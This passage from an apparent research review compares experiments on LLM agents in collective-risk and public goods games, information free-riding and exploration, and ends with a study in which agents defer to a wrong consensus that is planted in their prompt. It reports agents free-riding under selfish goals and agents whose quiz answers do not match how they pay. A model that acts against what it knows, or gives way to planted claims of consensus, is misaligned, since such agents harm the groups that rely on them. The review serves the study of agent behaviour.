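The basic prompt calls the pool a "climate account" and says that the group "must" reach the target. It states twice that the target works out at 2 per player per round, and it never gives the agent a goal. Any of these features might have produced the payments, so Huynh and colleagues changed each one separately.

Deleting the two mentions of an even split did not make any model contribute significantly less. Gemini's agents still contributed exactly 2 units in every round 97 percent of the time, an amount they could work out from the target and the number of players. Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.8 units, and Grok's rose to 40, all it had. Qwen's groups now always reached the target, but their expected payoff fell by half because they had so little left.

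Agents also kept making most of the zero-risk payments when the prompt was worded neutrally, without the climate account and the "must". Adding an opening with the words "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff" had a much larger effect.

| Model, with this goal stated | Paid at zero risk | Paid at 10% risk | Paid at 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
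| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Much of what the agents paid at zero risk was therefore due to their goal being left open. An agent working for a hospital or a brewery would normally have a goal, so the middle columns of this table are probably a better guide to its behaviour than the columns of the first table.

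GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to the benchmark. At 10 percent risk its groups never reached the target, so the 7.7 units an agent contributed were wasted, but it could still expect to keep about 29 units, compared with 20 if it contributed a fair share. Claude Haiku and Gemini still contributed the full share at 10 percent, which may be habit or strong risk aversion. The experiment used only one wording of the goal, and no version told agents to maximise the group's payoff. It is therefore unclear whether any explicit goal would have stopped the zero-risk contributions or whether the goal had to be selfish.

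### Right answers and unchanged payments

The agents may have paid at low risk because they got the arithmetic wrong. To check this, Huynh and colleagues interrupted some games to question one agent in separate calls, which did not affect its play. One question was whether an agent ends up with more cash on average by paying 2 every round and reaching the target or by paying nothing and missing it.

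When asked whether contributing nothing would earn more, Claude Haiku's agents answered correctly every time, Gemini's 99 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna's 84 percent. At 10 percent risk, they nearly always answered in the first half of the game that it would, yet they contributed an average of 20.1 units in those games, compared with 20.3 at 90 percent risk. Qwen's agents always answered that contributing nothing was better, even at 90 percent risk, where that is false, but they still contributed 18 units.

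This gap is weaker evidence than it may seem. The question specifies what the group will achieve, while a player has to guess. The question is also about average cash, and the basic prompt had no instruction to maximise that. A very cautious player could therefore answer correctly and still pay. But the gap does rule out using a quiz to predict play, because an agent can pass a test on the value of protection and then ignore that value when it spends money.

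### Partners who follow a script

Another 1,000 games placed one model beside five scripted partners, without telling it that they followed a script. In half of these games, the partners always contributed 0 or always contributed 4. The model could not change the outcome of these 500 games, so its best response was to contribute nothing, but no model ever did. Across all 1,000 games, the models matched the best payoff only 186 times, and each time the optimal contribution happened to be the usual 20 units.

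An agent that does not know its partners has a reason to contribute at first, because doing so might encourage them to contribute too. That reason disappears once the history shows that the group has met the target or can no longer reach it, which happened by the end of round seven at the latest in these games. Gemini, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.6 Luna then stopped contributing almost completely, while Qwen contributed another 10 units per game on average and Grok another 14. The prompt did not display the running total, so arithmetic errors could explain some of these later contributions, but the other three models evidently had enough information to stop.

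Most of these models reacted to their partners but barely to the danger. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained between 69 and 92 percent of the variation in payments, while the risk explained at most 5 percent, even counting its interaction with the type of partner. For a player that always made the best response, the risk would have explained half. Grok's payments depended mainly on its own first payment, which was 2 in about half of its games and 4 in the rest. It then mostly repeated that amount.

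### One dropout in a mixed group

When agents work for different parties, they will often run on different models. Huynh and colleagues ran 1,500 games with two models in each group and found some free-riding. A GPT-5.6 Luna agent paid only 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok agents, compared with about 19 when grouped with five agents of another model. Most of that reduction came while the pool was still short of the target, so Luna was leaving Grok to pay. Gemini and Claude Haiku also paid less when grouped with Grok, but mainly because Grok filled the pool early and they stopped paying once it was full, which saved money at no one's expense.

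Qwen's dropout did more damage. Six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when Qwen replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. At high risk, Gemini agents pay exactly what the planner would want, so they leave nothing to cover a missing payment. Groups of five Claude Haiku agents and one Qwen agent succeeded in all 30 games, because Claude Haiku tends to pay slightly more than its share. This small overpayment seems wasteful in self-play, but it helps cover the shortfall when a partner is unreliable.

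### Which models spread when users copy success

If people switch to whichever agent earns more, the mix of agents will change. Huynh and colleagues simulated this using the payoffs from the mixed games. In each step, one agent compares its earnings with another's and copies the other's model with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much more the other agent earns.

When all six agents in the population played in one group, Qwen usually took over. Everyone in a group faces the same pool and the same chance of disaster, so whoever contributes least keeps the most. In a group of one Qwen and five Geminis at 90 percent risk, the Qwen agent's expected payoff was 9.5 units and each Gemini's was 9.2. Without the Qwen agent, each Gemini would have kept 20. A population shaped by this process reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent if a model had been picked at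 random.

In a population of 30, where agents also compare themselves with agents in other groups, Gemini took over at 50 and 90 percent risk. If one of the 30 is a Qwen agent, each Gemini agent has a 5 in 29 chance of meeting it, so on average a Gemini agent keeps about 18.1 units, nearly twice as much as the Qwen agent. This result depends on which models are available and does not hold when payoffs only weakly affect copying.

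*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* seems to show the opposite, that larger numbers favour selfish agents. Three models wrote strategies in plain language and then turned them into code. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy, or used a word like "opportunistic", and half asked for a collective or altruistic one. In the collective-risk game, at least half of the group had to contribute in each round. A simulated population of 512 users then copied the choices that earned more.

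When the users played in groups of 64, 91 percent of them ended up with selfish strategies, and the groups achieved 23 percent of the possible range of payoffs. A group in which nobody contributes would score 24 percent on this scale, so protection had almost disappeared. Groups of four scored 57 percent, although most strategies were still selfish.

Huynh and colleagues kept each group at six players and added more groups, which allows habits to spread from successful groups. The other study enlarged the group itself, so one player's payment was much less likely to decide the outcome. For an organisation choosing an agent, the number of parties exposed to the same hazard may therefore matter more than the total number of agents.

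### Games in which agents free-ride

Other experiments have found much more free-riding, mostly in public goods games, which have no target. The game multiplies whatever the players contribute and divides it equally among them, so everyone gains if everyone contributes, but each player gains more by keeping their own money.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of one model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first chose between two groups. Only members of one group, the sanctioning institution, could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. Each agent then contributed up to 20 tokens, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the members of that agent's group. If all seven agents chose the same group, each contributed token returned only 0.23 tokens to its contributor.

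The study compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Mean contribution | Chose the sanctioning institution | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
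| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and nearly all of them ended up in the sanctioning institution. They punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. The best models matched people's contributions while punishing much less, but it is unclear how well such light punishment would work against an agent determined to free-ride.

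Agents could join the sanctioning institution and still do badly. Those running on o3-mini at high effort ended with 37 tokens per round on average, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. Only punishment can push the average below 40, because contributions add to the group's total and rewards only move tokens between agents. Each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target.

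Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six newer or comparable models in four single-round games, including a three-player public goods game, and told each agent to maximise its own points. Every model except GPT-4o took the selfish option (defected) almost every time. On average, groups got only 7 percent of the way from the payoff when everyone defects to the payoff when everyone cooperates.

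*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* adds a delay, so groups must contribute for some time before they get any return, much as a town must build a flood wall before it protects anyone. Agents running on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, drifted into free-riding and their groups stagnated, while groups running on another, Llama3-8B, reached the profitable stage. Groups that mixed different types of agent were also more likely to escape stagnation.

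### Why the results differ

The games differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Goal in the prompt | Rounds | What agents see of earlier play | Can paying be in an agent's own interest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huynh and colleagues | none, or own cash | 10 | every player's payments | yes, at 50% risk or more |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | none | 15 | payments and sanctions, without lasting names | only through rewards, punishment or influence |
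| Tewolde and colleagues | own points | 1 | nothing | no, in the public goods game |
| *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* | selfish or collective | 20 | how many paid in the last round | yes, if one payment decides the outcome |

Comparing results for models that appear in two studies shows how much the set-up matters. GPT-4o never free-rode in the 15-round game, but it free-rode about 80 percent of the time in *CoopEval*'s public goods game, where it had a selfish goal, no future rounds, and nobody who could reward or punish it. This happened even though the incentive to contribute was stronger in *CoopEval*, where a player got back half of each unit instead of 0.23. When Tewolde and colleagues let the same players meet repeatedly, that change alone raised the average payoff from 7 to 59 percent of the way to full cooperation.

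Claude Haiku 4.5 also contributed by habit. With no stated goal, it contributed a little over a fair share at every risk level. When a prompt asked it to write selfish strategies for a collective-risk game, those strategies contributed in only 19 percent of the situations tested, compared with 79 percent for its collective strategies. Instructions from a principal can apparently overcome the habit, though the two games' different rules may also explain some of the change.

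An obvious even split probably helps the agents in Huynh and colleagues' game, because it gives them a focal point, a choice that stands out so clearly that players can settle on it without talking. Six players reach the target of 120 in ten rounds if each contributes 2 per round. A public goods game has no such number, because the group does best when everyone contributes everything, but each player does best by contributing nothing. In the game with coded strategies, half of the players have to contribute, and the rules don't determine which half.

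Model generation may also matter. The newer models in *CoopEval* defected more than GPT-4o did. But Huynh and colleagues found that most of the even newer models they tested contributed, so any explanation based on a model's age must also account for the differences between the games.

### Whether better reasoning makes agents less cooperative

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate less, and the agents' explanations give this some support. An o1-mini agent justified paying nothing by saying it would "maximize my own payoff". Agents in groups where cooperation collapsed cited Nash equilibrium and free-riding much more often than those in successful groups. The contrast between o1-mini and Llama also remained after changes to the game's settings and the prompt's wording.

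But these models differ in much more than reasoning. All the reasoning models in the study came from OpenAI, while the most cooperative model came from Meta. The cleanest comparison is within o3-mini, which ran at three levels of reasoning effort. Its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6. That trend is also uncertain, because the highest effort level was run only once, and in that run some agents contributed a great deal and others almost nothing. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* describes its free-riding model as the better reasoner, but it compares only two models, from different companies.

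*CoopEval* tested this more directly by running Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on and off, and both versions defected. Qwen3-30B, another model without reasoning, also defected. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models without reasoning may have learned this behaviour because their makers now train them on text produced by reasoning models. That explanation is speculative, but the result makes it hard to attribute defection to the extra reasoning at the time of the decision.

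Calling agents "cooperative" because they contribute more can also mislead. In a one-round public goods game, an agent told to maximise its own points is following its instructions when it defects. When a hazard has a threshold, however, contributing can be worthwhile for the agent that does it. An agent that reasons well should contribute less when the risk is 10 percent and in full when it is 90 percent, provided that the others are likely to contribute. GPT-5.6 Luna did this once it had a goal. At 10 percent it did better than the models that contributed in full, but a score that only counted contributions would have given it a lower score than them.

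A fair test would take one model, vary only how long it reasons, and have it play many games in which contributing is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. None of these studies does all of that. For now, they support the narrower conclusion that many recent models will free-ride when given a selfish goal and a game in which free-riding always leaves them better off than contributing.

### When there is no target to divide

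In nearly all of these games, the agents know how much effort is needed to prevent the loss. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also puts a language model in a collective-risk game, with one scripted partner, where the loss depends on whether contributions reach a set threshold. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026), the probability of the loss is uncertain and some players pay to learn it, but the uncertainty does not extend to the effort needed to prevent the loss. Its players are also simple rules in a mathematical model rather than language models.

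The closest match is the hidden-threshold game in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*. Its threshold is 800 tokens, which all ten agents together would reach by giving everything they have for four rounds. The prompt gives them no range or odds for the threshold, so they face ambiguity, but they risk missing a reward rather than suffering harm. To measure how ambiguity affects agents facing a hazard, an experimenter would have to run the same game with a known threshold, with known odds and with unknown odds, as Dannenberg and colleagues did with people.

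A habit of contributing could help the group under those conditions. In the human game with 13 equally likely targets, selfish players have no reason to fill the pool beyond 40 units, which leaves the group with an expected 61.5. Six agents that each contributed 20 out of habit would fill the pool to 120 and keep an expected 70.2, close to the planner's 72.2.

The habit of contributing may depend on knowing the target. Gemini's agents could work out the even split without a hint because the prompt still gave the target of 120. Qwen and Grok had the same number but contributed nearly everything they had once the hint was gone. With an unknown target, an agent might aim for the middle of the range, as people did in their proposals, contribute far too much, or stop contributing altogether. Different models in the same group might well respond differently.

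## Who pays to find out what the danger is

A group that is unsure about a hazard can sometimes pay to learn more. The result is itself a public good, because one agent can use it without leaving less for the others, and it is hard to keep secret once someone acts on it. If the hospital starts buying bottled water, the hotel can guess what the laboratory found. So each agent has a reason to let another pay for the test, even before the group argues over who pays for the response.

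### The value of one test

The test in the water example was conclusive, but most tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose six agents face a hazard that has a 40 percent chance of being real. If it is real and they do nothing, they lose a total of 240. A joint response costs 120 and prevents the loss. A test costs 10 and is right 80 percent of the time, and every agent sees the result. The agents share the loss and the cost of the response equally.

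Without a test, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.4 × 240 = 96. That is less than the 120 it costs to respond, so the planner waits. The planner would respond only if the chance of harm were above 50 percent.

The test comes back positive with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the hazard is real is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, after a positive result and 0.08/0.56, or about 0.14, after a negative one. The planner responds to the hazard after a positive result and ignores it after a negative one, for an expected cost of 0.44 × 120 + 0.08 × 240 = 72. The expected cost without the test is 96, so the test is worth 24 to the group, or 14 after subtracting its cost of 10.

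Each agent's share of that 24 is only 4. An agent that pays 10 for the test loses 6, so none of them buys it. Even a test that never erred would be worth 48 to the group but only 8 to each agent, which is still less than the price of 10. Splitting the bill would solve the problem, since each agent would pay 1.67 for a benefit of 4. In a group of two, each agent's share would be 12, so either one would gain by buying the test alone.

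A test is valuable only if it might change what the group does. If the initial chance of harm were 10 percent, a positive result would raise it to only 31 percent, and the planner would still wait. With these costs, the test is worthless when the initial chance is below 20 percent or above 80 percent. A group that leaves a hazard untested may therefore be free-riding, or it may have judged correctly that the result would not change its decision.

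### Waiting for someone else's trial

Often the only way to learn about an option is to use it. Economists study this with bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options and learns their payoffs only by trying them. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the problem to several players who face the same unknown option and learn from one another's results.

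Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, made the problem easier to solve. Each player divides their time between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky option that is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. The risky option produces successes, at random times, only if it is good, so the first success by any player shows everyone that it is good. Until then, every failed trial makes everyone more pessimistic. Keller and colleagues give the example of health authorities deciding how many patients should receive a new drug when they can all see one another's results.

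Let s be what the safe option pays per second, g the average payoff of a good risky option, λ the rate at which a good option produces successes, and r the rate at which players discount the future. A planner in charge of n players would have them all keep trying until the chance that the option is good falls to:

rs / [(r + nλ)(g − s) + rs]

The formula includes the number of players, n, because a success helps all of them. The table uses s = 10, g = 25, λ = 1/100, r = 1/120 and a starting probability of 1/2 that the option is good.

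| Players who share results | Planner stops when the chance falls to | Combined seconds of failed trials by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 119 |
| 2 | 16% | 163 |
| 3 | 13% | 193 |

Selfish players stop at 23 percent no matter how many there are. Keller and colleagues prove this for all equilibria in which players base their choices on the current odds and switch options a limited number of times. Whoever makes the last trial has no reason to go further than a person alone would. Adding players may speed up the search, but the group gives up after the same amount of evidence.

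Free-riding also starts before that point. When the chance is a little above 23 percent, a lone player would still experiment, but a player in a group would rather watch others do it. In theory, no equilibrium has one player doing all the remaining trials. A player who learns from someone else's trials has better prospects, and in this model better prospects make a player more willing to experiment. The watcher would therefore step in early and the one experimenting would step back, so they have to swap roles at least once.

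Bolton and Harris found an opposing effect, which they call the encouragement effect. In their model, results are noisy, so a promising trial makes the other players more optimistic and more likely to run their own trials, from which the first player learns. The effect disappears in the simpler model because the first player learns everything from one success. A group that faces a hazard might therefore investigate more when each test gives only suggestive evidence, provided that an early result can prompt others to test too.

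### How people share the work of experimenting

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) tested the theory on 100 students in groups of two or three, using the values in the table above. (They list lower stopping points for a planner, 10 percent for pairs and 5 percent for trios, but the formula gives 16 and 13 percent.) Players saw their partners' choices and payoffs throughout. In some groups, the risky option was either good for everyone or bad for everyone. In the control groups, it was good or bad for each player independently, so a partner's results were no help.

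The comparison separates free-riding from a general reluctance to experiment. In the range where theory predicts free-riding, players who could learn from partners used the risky option 51 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent in the control groups. Before the first success, exactly one person was experimenting 63 percent of the time in pairs that shared information, compared with 20 percent in control pairs. Players who shared information earned more, although for pairs the difference could be due to chance.

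Some of the drop is harder to attribute to strategy, because players who shared information also experimented less at the start, when the odds were so good that the risky option was the better choice whatever anyone else did. In pairs, the gap between the sharing and control groups was larger in the free-riding range than at the start, as the theory suggests, but in trios it was not significantly larger.

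People seem to notice whose turn it is to test. In *Be My Guinea Pig*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009) paired players who had different safe payoffs and did not know the risky option's odds. Suppose a success pays 100, each trial is a single draw, and players treat every probability of success as equally likely, so that a trial pays 50 on average. A player whose partner stays safe should then try the risky option even if the safe one pays slightly more than 50, up to about 56, because the result will improve the next choice. If the partner is already trying it, the player should join in only if the safe payoff is below 50. When just one player in the experiment tried the risky option in the first period, it was the one the theory predicted at least 96 percent of the time. But players also undervalued information. *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab*, the published version, likewise reports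 a bias towards too little experimentation alongside a clear strategic effect.

The theory also predicts that the player with the better safe option experiments less. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) show this for cases where safe payoffs differ enough for each player to follow a simple stopping rule.

*How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025) reports a more hopeful result from an experiment with 384 students. They worked in pairs on a project that might be worthless, and a success by either partner paid both. Theory predicted that students would invest 34 percent of their budget in the first stage if partners could not see each other's effort, but only 10 percent if they could, because seeing a partner's effort fail is discouraging. Investing the whole budget would have been best for the pair. The students instead invested more when their effort was visible,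 and pairs largely overcame free-riding. Brütt attributes this to partners leading by example and setting a norm of trying hard.

In Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment, a player's success gave the partner only information, while in Brütt's it also gave the partner money. A shared hazard falls between the two, because a correct warning is only information, but the response to it can protect everybody.

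### Results as payment

If agents can withhold results, they can trade them for other results. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) presents a scheme for this that needs no money or binding contracts. A common plan assigns each agent an option to try. In each round, agents first prove which option they tried, and then only those who followed the plan exchange results. Anyone who deviates loses access to the others' results from then on.

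The checks have to come before the results, because otherwise an agent could take the easy option, collect what the others had learned and leave. With the checks first, following the plan is a Nash equilibrium, and the group learns as well as it would if every agent obeyed the plan. Barnea and colleagues mention language model agents doing similar tasks for different users as one application, but they have only proved theorems about the scheme.

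Excluding some agents from the result would be awkward when the hazard is shared. An excluded agent could still infer the result from what the others do. And if that agent controls a valve that must close to contain the contamination, keeping the result from it endangers the whole group.

### A working server that nobody tried

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) comes closest to testing whether language model agents will investigate an apparent problem. Its groups underuse a resource whose capacity has increased, much like a town that keeps a water main closed after the contamination has gone.

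Sixteen agents each had one job to finish within four rounds, using server A or server B. B could process two jobs per round. A was down for the first two rounds and then recovered, with room for six jobs. But every agent saw a status report that was two rounds old, so it still listed A's capacity as zero. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions were to finish their own job.

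Ezaki and colleagues tested whether agents would try A unprompted by having a program send everyone to B for the first two rounds. This left 12 jobs unfinished, and the agents then chose freely. The table shows how many GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) agents chose A. The reminder repeated rules the agents already had about report times and capacity. The 69-word description explained that A might start out unavailable and could recover once, without saying when.

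| Model and layout of the status report | Base instructions | With reminder | With description of possible recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, compact | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Luna, expanded | 0% | 0% | 58.3% |
| Haiku, compact | 0% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Haiku, expanded | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |

Agents never tried A in the 1,152 decisions they made under the base instructions or the reminder. Free-riding is an unlikely explanation, because agents could not see one another's requests or successes and so had little to gain by waiting for another agent to go first. The need to give up a chance at B does not explain it either. Each agent had a one in six chance of finishing that round at B, where 12 agents competed for two places. An agent that tried A alone was sure to finish if A had recovered, so trying A was worthwhile if the chance of recovery was above one in six. The group had even less to lose, since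 B would have processed two jobs even if ten agents had gone to A.

The base instructions never mentioned that A could recover, so the agents may have taken the zero as permanent. But the description alone was not enough with the compact report, which gave one observation time for both servers. The expanded report gave each server its own time, labelled the figures as delayed and added other fields. In a separate test, adding only the separate times raised the share choosing A by 92 percentage points for Luna and 71 for Haiku. The agents apparently needed to know that things could change and to notice that their information was old.

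The layout mattered less in full runs, where agents had often tried A and failed before A recovered. When Luna had the compact report and a summary of recent traffic in these runs, it missed 61 percent of deadlines under the base instructions and 7 percent with the description.

### Too many agents follow the same success

Next, Ezaki and colleagues had the program send one agent to A, where it succeeded. That left nine jobs and one round. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the servers finish min(m, 6) + min(b, 2) jobs, so they can finish at most eight of the nine.

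When the agents knew that A could recover, showing them the success raised the share choosing A from 8–27 percent to 74–100 percent, depending on the model and layout. Every Haiku agent chose A, so only six of the nine jobs finished and B went unused. This was a mistake for each agent as well as for the group, because when the other eight choose A, the ninth has a two in three chance of finishing there but is certain to finish at B.

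The problem recurred when Ezaki and colleagues tested five models with the expanded report. If nine agents each chose A independently with the best possible probability, they would finish 7.4 jobs on average. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished about six, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite finished 4.9 because too many of its agents chose B.

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice when they read the same prompt, so the remedy was to make their prompts differ. When each agent was also given its own random number between 0 and 1, with no instructions for using it, Sol's and Gemini's groups both finished 7.4 jobs. When all nine agents in a group were given the same number, those gains mostly or entirely vanished, and Sol's groups did worse than with no number. Haiku kept choosing A whatever number it was given.

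The same similarity could determine who investigates a hazard. With the expanded report, a group of Haiku agents went from no trials to nearly everyone trying A at once, although the group needed only one agent to find out. A random number might help pick a tester, but Ezaki and colleagues used one only to divide the work after the discovery.

### Agents that settle too early

Single agents often explore too little even when no other agent could explore for them. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to pass 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two helpers. One helper was right 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, but the agent had to discover this from their results. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each did the task 30 times. All three tended to settle on one helper within a few questions and stay with it, even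 though it was sometimes the worse one.

The stakes in this game are low, since always using the worse helper means five fewer correct answers out of 50 on average. The two helpers are so similar that even asking each one 25 questions would often fail to show which is better. More worryingly, the agents rarely went back to check. A standard algorithm that favours options with few trials usually ended up choosing the better helper. On harder tasks, telling agents to balance exploring with using what they knew often worked worse than choosing a helper at random.

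Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave models the same bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs, that people had played in earlier experiments. People use both random exploration, which is unpredictable choice, and directed exploration, which favours the options a player knows least about. When two options had fixed average payoffs, models that reasoned before answering explored in both ways about as much as people did. When four options had payoffs that drifted over 300 rounds, the models were worse than people at checking the uncertain ones. These models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now well behind the best, so newer ones may do better. But many hazards change over time, and a group that has stopped checking will miss the change.

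These results make it harder to claim that agents free-ride on information. An agent that does not run a test in a group may be leaving it to others, or it might not have run the test alone either. Hoelzemann and Klein could distinguish these cases because their control groups faced the same choices without useful information from partners. The experiments by Ezaki, Choi and Zhang and their colleagues have no such comparison. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, one agent's trial of an unknown option does inform all ten, and groups tended to do better when agents could see more of one another's past actions.

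### Whether agents also test too much

Over-exploration can mean three things, and the evidence differs for each: a group runs too many tests, several members pay for the same information, or the tests do harm.

In the six-agent example, the planner should buy one test and stop, so even two would be too many. A second test after a positive result would be worth 8.7, which is less than its price of 10. After a negative result it would be worth nothing, because even a contradictory answer would only return the chance of harm to 40 percent, where the planner waits anyway. (Longer series of tests need a general stopping rule.)

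People sometimes put too much into gathering information. In the two games that ran long enough to show it, Hoelzemann and Klein's control players used the risky option between 66 and 76 percent of the time after the odds had fallen below 23 percent, when they should have stopped. Hoelzemann and Klein also cite experiments by Anderson in which people explored too little but would pay more than theory predicts for perfect information. Nothing comparable has turned up in the bandit studies of language model agents, where the usual fault was settling too soon. But those games do not charge separately for information, so they are a poor test of whether agents would keep buying reports.

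The evidence of duplication is better. If two of the six agents buy a test at the same moment, the second test costs the group 10 and adds only 3.8 to the value of the first. If all six buy one, they spend 60, although certainty would be worth only 48. Ezaki's Haiku agents did something similar when the description and expanded report prompted them to try A. In 11 of 12 groups nobody used B, and on average the groups finished 6.1 of a possible 8 jobs. The example is imperfect because an agent that tried A also had a chance of finishing its own job. Hoelzemann and Klein's pairs duplicated less, perhaps because they could watch each other and take turns.

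Avoiding duplicate work may not help much if learning from others also takes a lot of resources. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), agents could adopt procedures that their peers had worked out, but choosing a peer and reading its procedure drew on the same budget of tokens (the units of text a model processes) as doing the task. Agents did build on their peers' skills, but when the models themselves controlled this learning, the populations did no better than independent learners with the same budget.

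Dangerous tests reverse the usual incentive, because the tester shares the harm with everyone else. Suppose the test in the six-agent example disturbs the pipes and has a 15 percent chance of causing a further loss of 240, for an expected loss of 36. Suppose the brewery also gains an extra 15 because the answer lets it restart production sooner. The brewery pays 10 for the test and bears 6 of the expected loss, but it gains 4 from the information and 15 from restarting sooner, for a net gain of 3. Each of the other five agents loses 2 on average, so the group loses 7.

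Economists have models for this kind of test. Brütt contrasts games in which news arrives as a breakthrough with games in which it arrives as a breakdown, which leaves the players worse off. In a breakdown game, each trial without an accident makes the players more confident, so they may keep going until one happens. None of the experiments with agents described here included such a danger. An agent that tried server A without success lost one turn, and an agent that chose the wrong helper got some arithmetic wrong.

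## Why groups delay and leave the alarm to others

An agent may decline to buy a test to save money, because the test can cost more than the agent's share of the benefit. Raising an alarm usually costs little, yet groups often delay that too. One reason is that each member takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Members may also expect somebody else to act, or hold separate clues that look harmless until somebody combines them.

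### Taking calm as evidence

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) had male students fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke came in through a wall vent. They ended each session after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke.

| Who was in the room | Reports within six minutes |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of students |
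| Three students, none of them actors | at least one student in 38% of groups |

If each student in a group of three had a 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke regardless of what the others did, at least one student would have reported it in 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³). At least one student reported it in only three of the eight groups. The sample is small, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

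Being with other people made the students slower even to notice the smoke. Within five seconds, 63 percent of those who were alone had noticed it, compared with 26 percent of those in groups. Afterwards, the students who had not reported the smoke said they had decided there was no fire, not that they had left the report to someone else. Some thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a gas meant to make them answer truthfully.

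Treating silence as evidence can be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of the six agents on the water main puts the chance of contamination at 30 percent. It thinks each of the other five would have had a 60 percent chance of speaking up if the water were contaminated and a 10 percent chance if it were clean. Each silence then multiplies the odds of contamination by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and five silences bring the chance to under 1 percent. The agent makes a mistake if it counts the five silences as separate judgements when the others are quiet because they are watching one another. In that case, their silence is almost no evidence about the water.

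Later research supports the bystander effect but finds that its strength depends on the situation. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from over 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations and when the other bystanders were ordinary participants instead of passive actors.

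In an earlier experiment by Fischer's group, reported in the magazine The Psychologist, the presence of another person reduced helping much less when the danger was greater. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50 percent of participants went to help if they were alone and 6 percent if someone was with them. When he was large, the figures were 44 and 40 percent. Fischer and colleagues think people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, so they would need to infer less from others' behaviour.

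The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places. In the recordings, a bystander stepped in about 90 percent of the time, and most often when the most people were present. A bigger crowd can make help more likely even if each person is less likely to help. But an unexplained sensor reading, like smoke from a vent, is harder to recognize as a danger than an open fight.

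### Agents that defer to a reported consensus

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested whether the views of other agents can override a model's own reasoning. Three models had to follow three linked entries in a log to find an identification number. Every prompt also contained a wrong number as a preliminary guess. Some prompts mentioned one auditor whose job was to correct errors. Others described two, three or five auditors who all agreed on the wrong number. The auditors existed only in the text of the prompts.

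The log entries sat inside background text from one of three benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and background text | No auditor | One auditor, no opinion | Two who agree on the wrong number | Five who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, software issues | 100 | 97 | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4, assistant questions | 100 | 96 | 43 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4, conversations | 98 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
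| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software issues | 100 | 100 | 83 | 95 |
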